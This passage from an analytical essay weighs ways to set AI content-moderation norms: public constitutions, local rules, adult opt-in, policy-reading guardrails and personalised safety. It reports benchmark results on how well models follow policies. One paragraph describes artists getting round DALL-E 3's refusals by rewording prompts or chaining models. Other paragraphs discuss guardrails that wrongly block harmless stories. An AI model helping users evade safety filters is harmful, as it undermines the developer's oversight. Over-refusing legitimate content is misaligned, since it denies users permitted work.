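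The organisers also had considerable influence. They supplied 21 starting statements, one of which said that the AI should protect free speech even when faced with offensive content. They removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant or, in their view, hateful or offensive, which left 275. Some filtering is unavoidable, but the organisers' own sense of what is offensive helped determine what the public could vote on, in a process meant to reduce the developer's control.

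The resulting model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's standard constitution, and did equally well on language and math tests. On contentious topics it tended to recast the question in positive terms instead of refusing. Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure how closely the model followed the public's principles, or test whether it blocked harmless sexual content.

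People affected by such a vote may try to work around its outcome. The queer artists in Taylor and colleagues' study got around DALL-E 3's refusals by varying their wording or by having one model refine the prompts for another. If harmless users learn to evade a filter, developers will find it harder to distinguish them from people who evade it for worse reasons.

### Local rules and adult opt-in

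Local rules suit norms that differ between places and burden dissenters little. With an "unwanted here" label, a Thai product could follow local custom without applying the restriction in Toronto. But a national rule still binds the country's dissenters, and it does nothing about harm that crosses borders. If one country permits sexual images of real people made without their consent, those images can still depict a woman in another country.

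An opt-in setting lets each adult decide instead. It suits the fetish story because an adult who never turns the setting on never sees the material, so Feinberg's weighing gives no reason for a ban. Operators would still have to keep children out, and OpenAI's trouble with age estimation shows that this is hard. They would also have to protect the record of who had opted in, since some users have good reason to fear exposure.

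The same setting would be useless for the non-consensual image, because the user can't consent on behalf of the person shown. Fraud and defamation also harm people who haven't consented. An opt-in system therefore needs a category of third-party harm that users cannot switch off, and that category must be narrow. If "society" counts as a third party, any taboo can be protected under it, and the opt-in has no purpose.

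*SafetyAnalyst* lets an operator adjust its weights, but it has only one weight for all sexual content, which makes it difficult to separate harm from distaste. An operator who lowers that weight to permit fetish stories also lowers it for any request for a non-consensual image that the system classifies as sexual content. An operator could fix this by using the finer categories of the AIR 2024 catalogue, on which the system is based.

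### Guardrails that read the operator's policy

Operators who want their own rules no longer have to train a classifier. Some newer guardrails take a written policy as input and report which of its rules a conversation breaks. In principle, this makes distaste easier to see, because an operator has to write down "no stories about fetishes" instead of leaving it hidden in thousands of labels. An operator who uses a ready-made filter accepts somebody else's standard. When Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine such filters on YouTube comments, about 17.5% of the comments were flagged by exactly one filter.

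Current models don't reliably follow detailed policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including sexual content and fraud. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed everything in invented concepts defined only in the policy. A model had to identify every rule that a conversation broke, usually five to seven, and no others.

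| Share of conversations with every broken rule correctly identified | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This standard is severe because a single mistaken rule counts as failure, and an operator who needs only a decision to block or allow could manage with a lower one. The models date from mid-2026, and later ones may do better. The middle column is the relevant one for the two examples, because a sensible policy would need a rule with an exception and a condition. It would let verified adults have explicit stories, except about real people, unless those people have consented. The safeguard model did far better when it judged one rule at a time, with 42.3% correct in the middle column, so operators can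 improve results considerably by splitting a policy up, though this takes more computing.

Many of the errors came from models reacting to words without accounting for their context. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as statements the chatbot endorsed. Models also applied exceptions because a phrase looked relevant, ignoring context that ruled those exceptions out. A guardrail that makes such errors could block a story in which a character refuses to do something repellent, even if neither the operator nor any annotator felt disgust.

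The drop in the last column raises another possibility. If models apply familiar ideas of safety when a policy is unfamiliar, a guardrail may block something that its operator permits but most policies forbid. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that directly. Even a perfect guardrail would enforce a rule based on an operator's taboo as accurately as a rule against fraud.

### Personalised safety

The remaining option is to predict what each user would consider harmful. Li and colleagues tested this with *PLURIHARMS*. They gave language models 100 of a participant's ratings and had them predict that person's ratings of the other 50 prompts. For comparison, they gave the models all participants' average ratings instead.

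| Model | Average error using one person's ratings | Average error using everyone's average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.5 points | 25.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 points | 25.4 points |
| GPT-4.1, with a written summary of the ratings | 23.3 points | 26.0 points |
| *SafetyAnalyst* | 31.1 points | 36.1 points |

The errors are on the 100-point scale, where random guessing would miss by 38.6 points. Personal examples reduced the error of the two GPT models by nearly a quarter. Average ratings hardly improved on the 26.3-point error that GPT-4.1 made with no examples. A written summary of someone's values provided only part of the benefit of the examples, so people's judgements evidently involve more than a short description of their principles can convey.

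An error of almost 20 points can still put many borderline prompts on the wrong side of a cut-off. Few users would rate 100 prompts before using a chatbot, although the researchers found effective ways to choose a smaller number of examples. Part of the gain may also come from learning that some people give high ratings to everything, which a model can pick up from a few examples without learning anything about their values.

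Predicting a participant's ratings more accurately doesn't necessarily mean judging harm better. If the ratings combine concern for victims with distaste for certain kinds of sex, a model that predicts them perfectly will have learned both. This does no damage when a user only wants to avoid unpleasant material, but it becomes a problem when the prediction is treated as a finding about harm and applied to other people, for instance when a parent's profile controls what a gay teenager can read. Filtering can also entrench a user's own taboos, because hiding whatever they once found revolting gives them fewer chances to reconsider. Li and colleagues acknowledge in *SafetyAnalyst* that people could steer such systems towards "harmful or biased preferences".

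Personalisation can also make a model too permissive. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual images of a former partner would get a model that treats such images as acceptable. As with opt-in, a user's preferences can reasonably decide whether the model writes a fetish story, but not whether it makes sexual images of a former partner.

Where other people's interests are involved, a shared rule has to decide, and consent won't always be a sufficient guide. Taylor and colleagues describe the Rupublicans Project, in which a married couple used AI to make satirical pictures of anti-LGBTQ+ politicians in drag and raised money for queer causes. The politicians presumably hadn't consented, and some of them, along with many of their voters, may have found the pictures disgusting. But politicians have long had to put up with unflattering caricature, and a rule that protected them from it would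 take away a form of protest from the people their policies affect. A policy writer who wants to allow these pictures and forbid the sexual image of a private person needs a rule that covers sexual exposure, deception and public office as well as consent.
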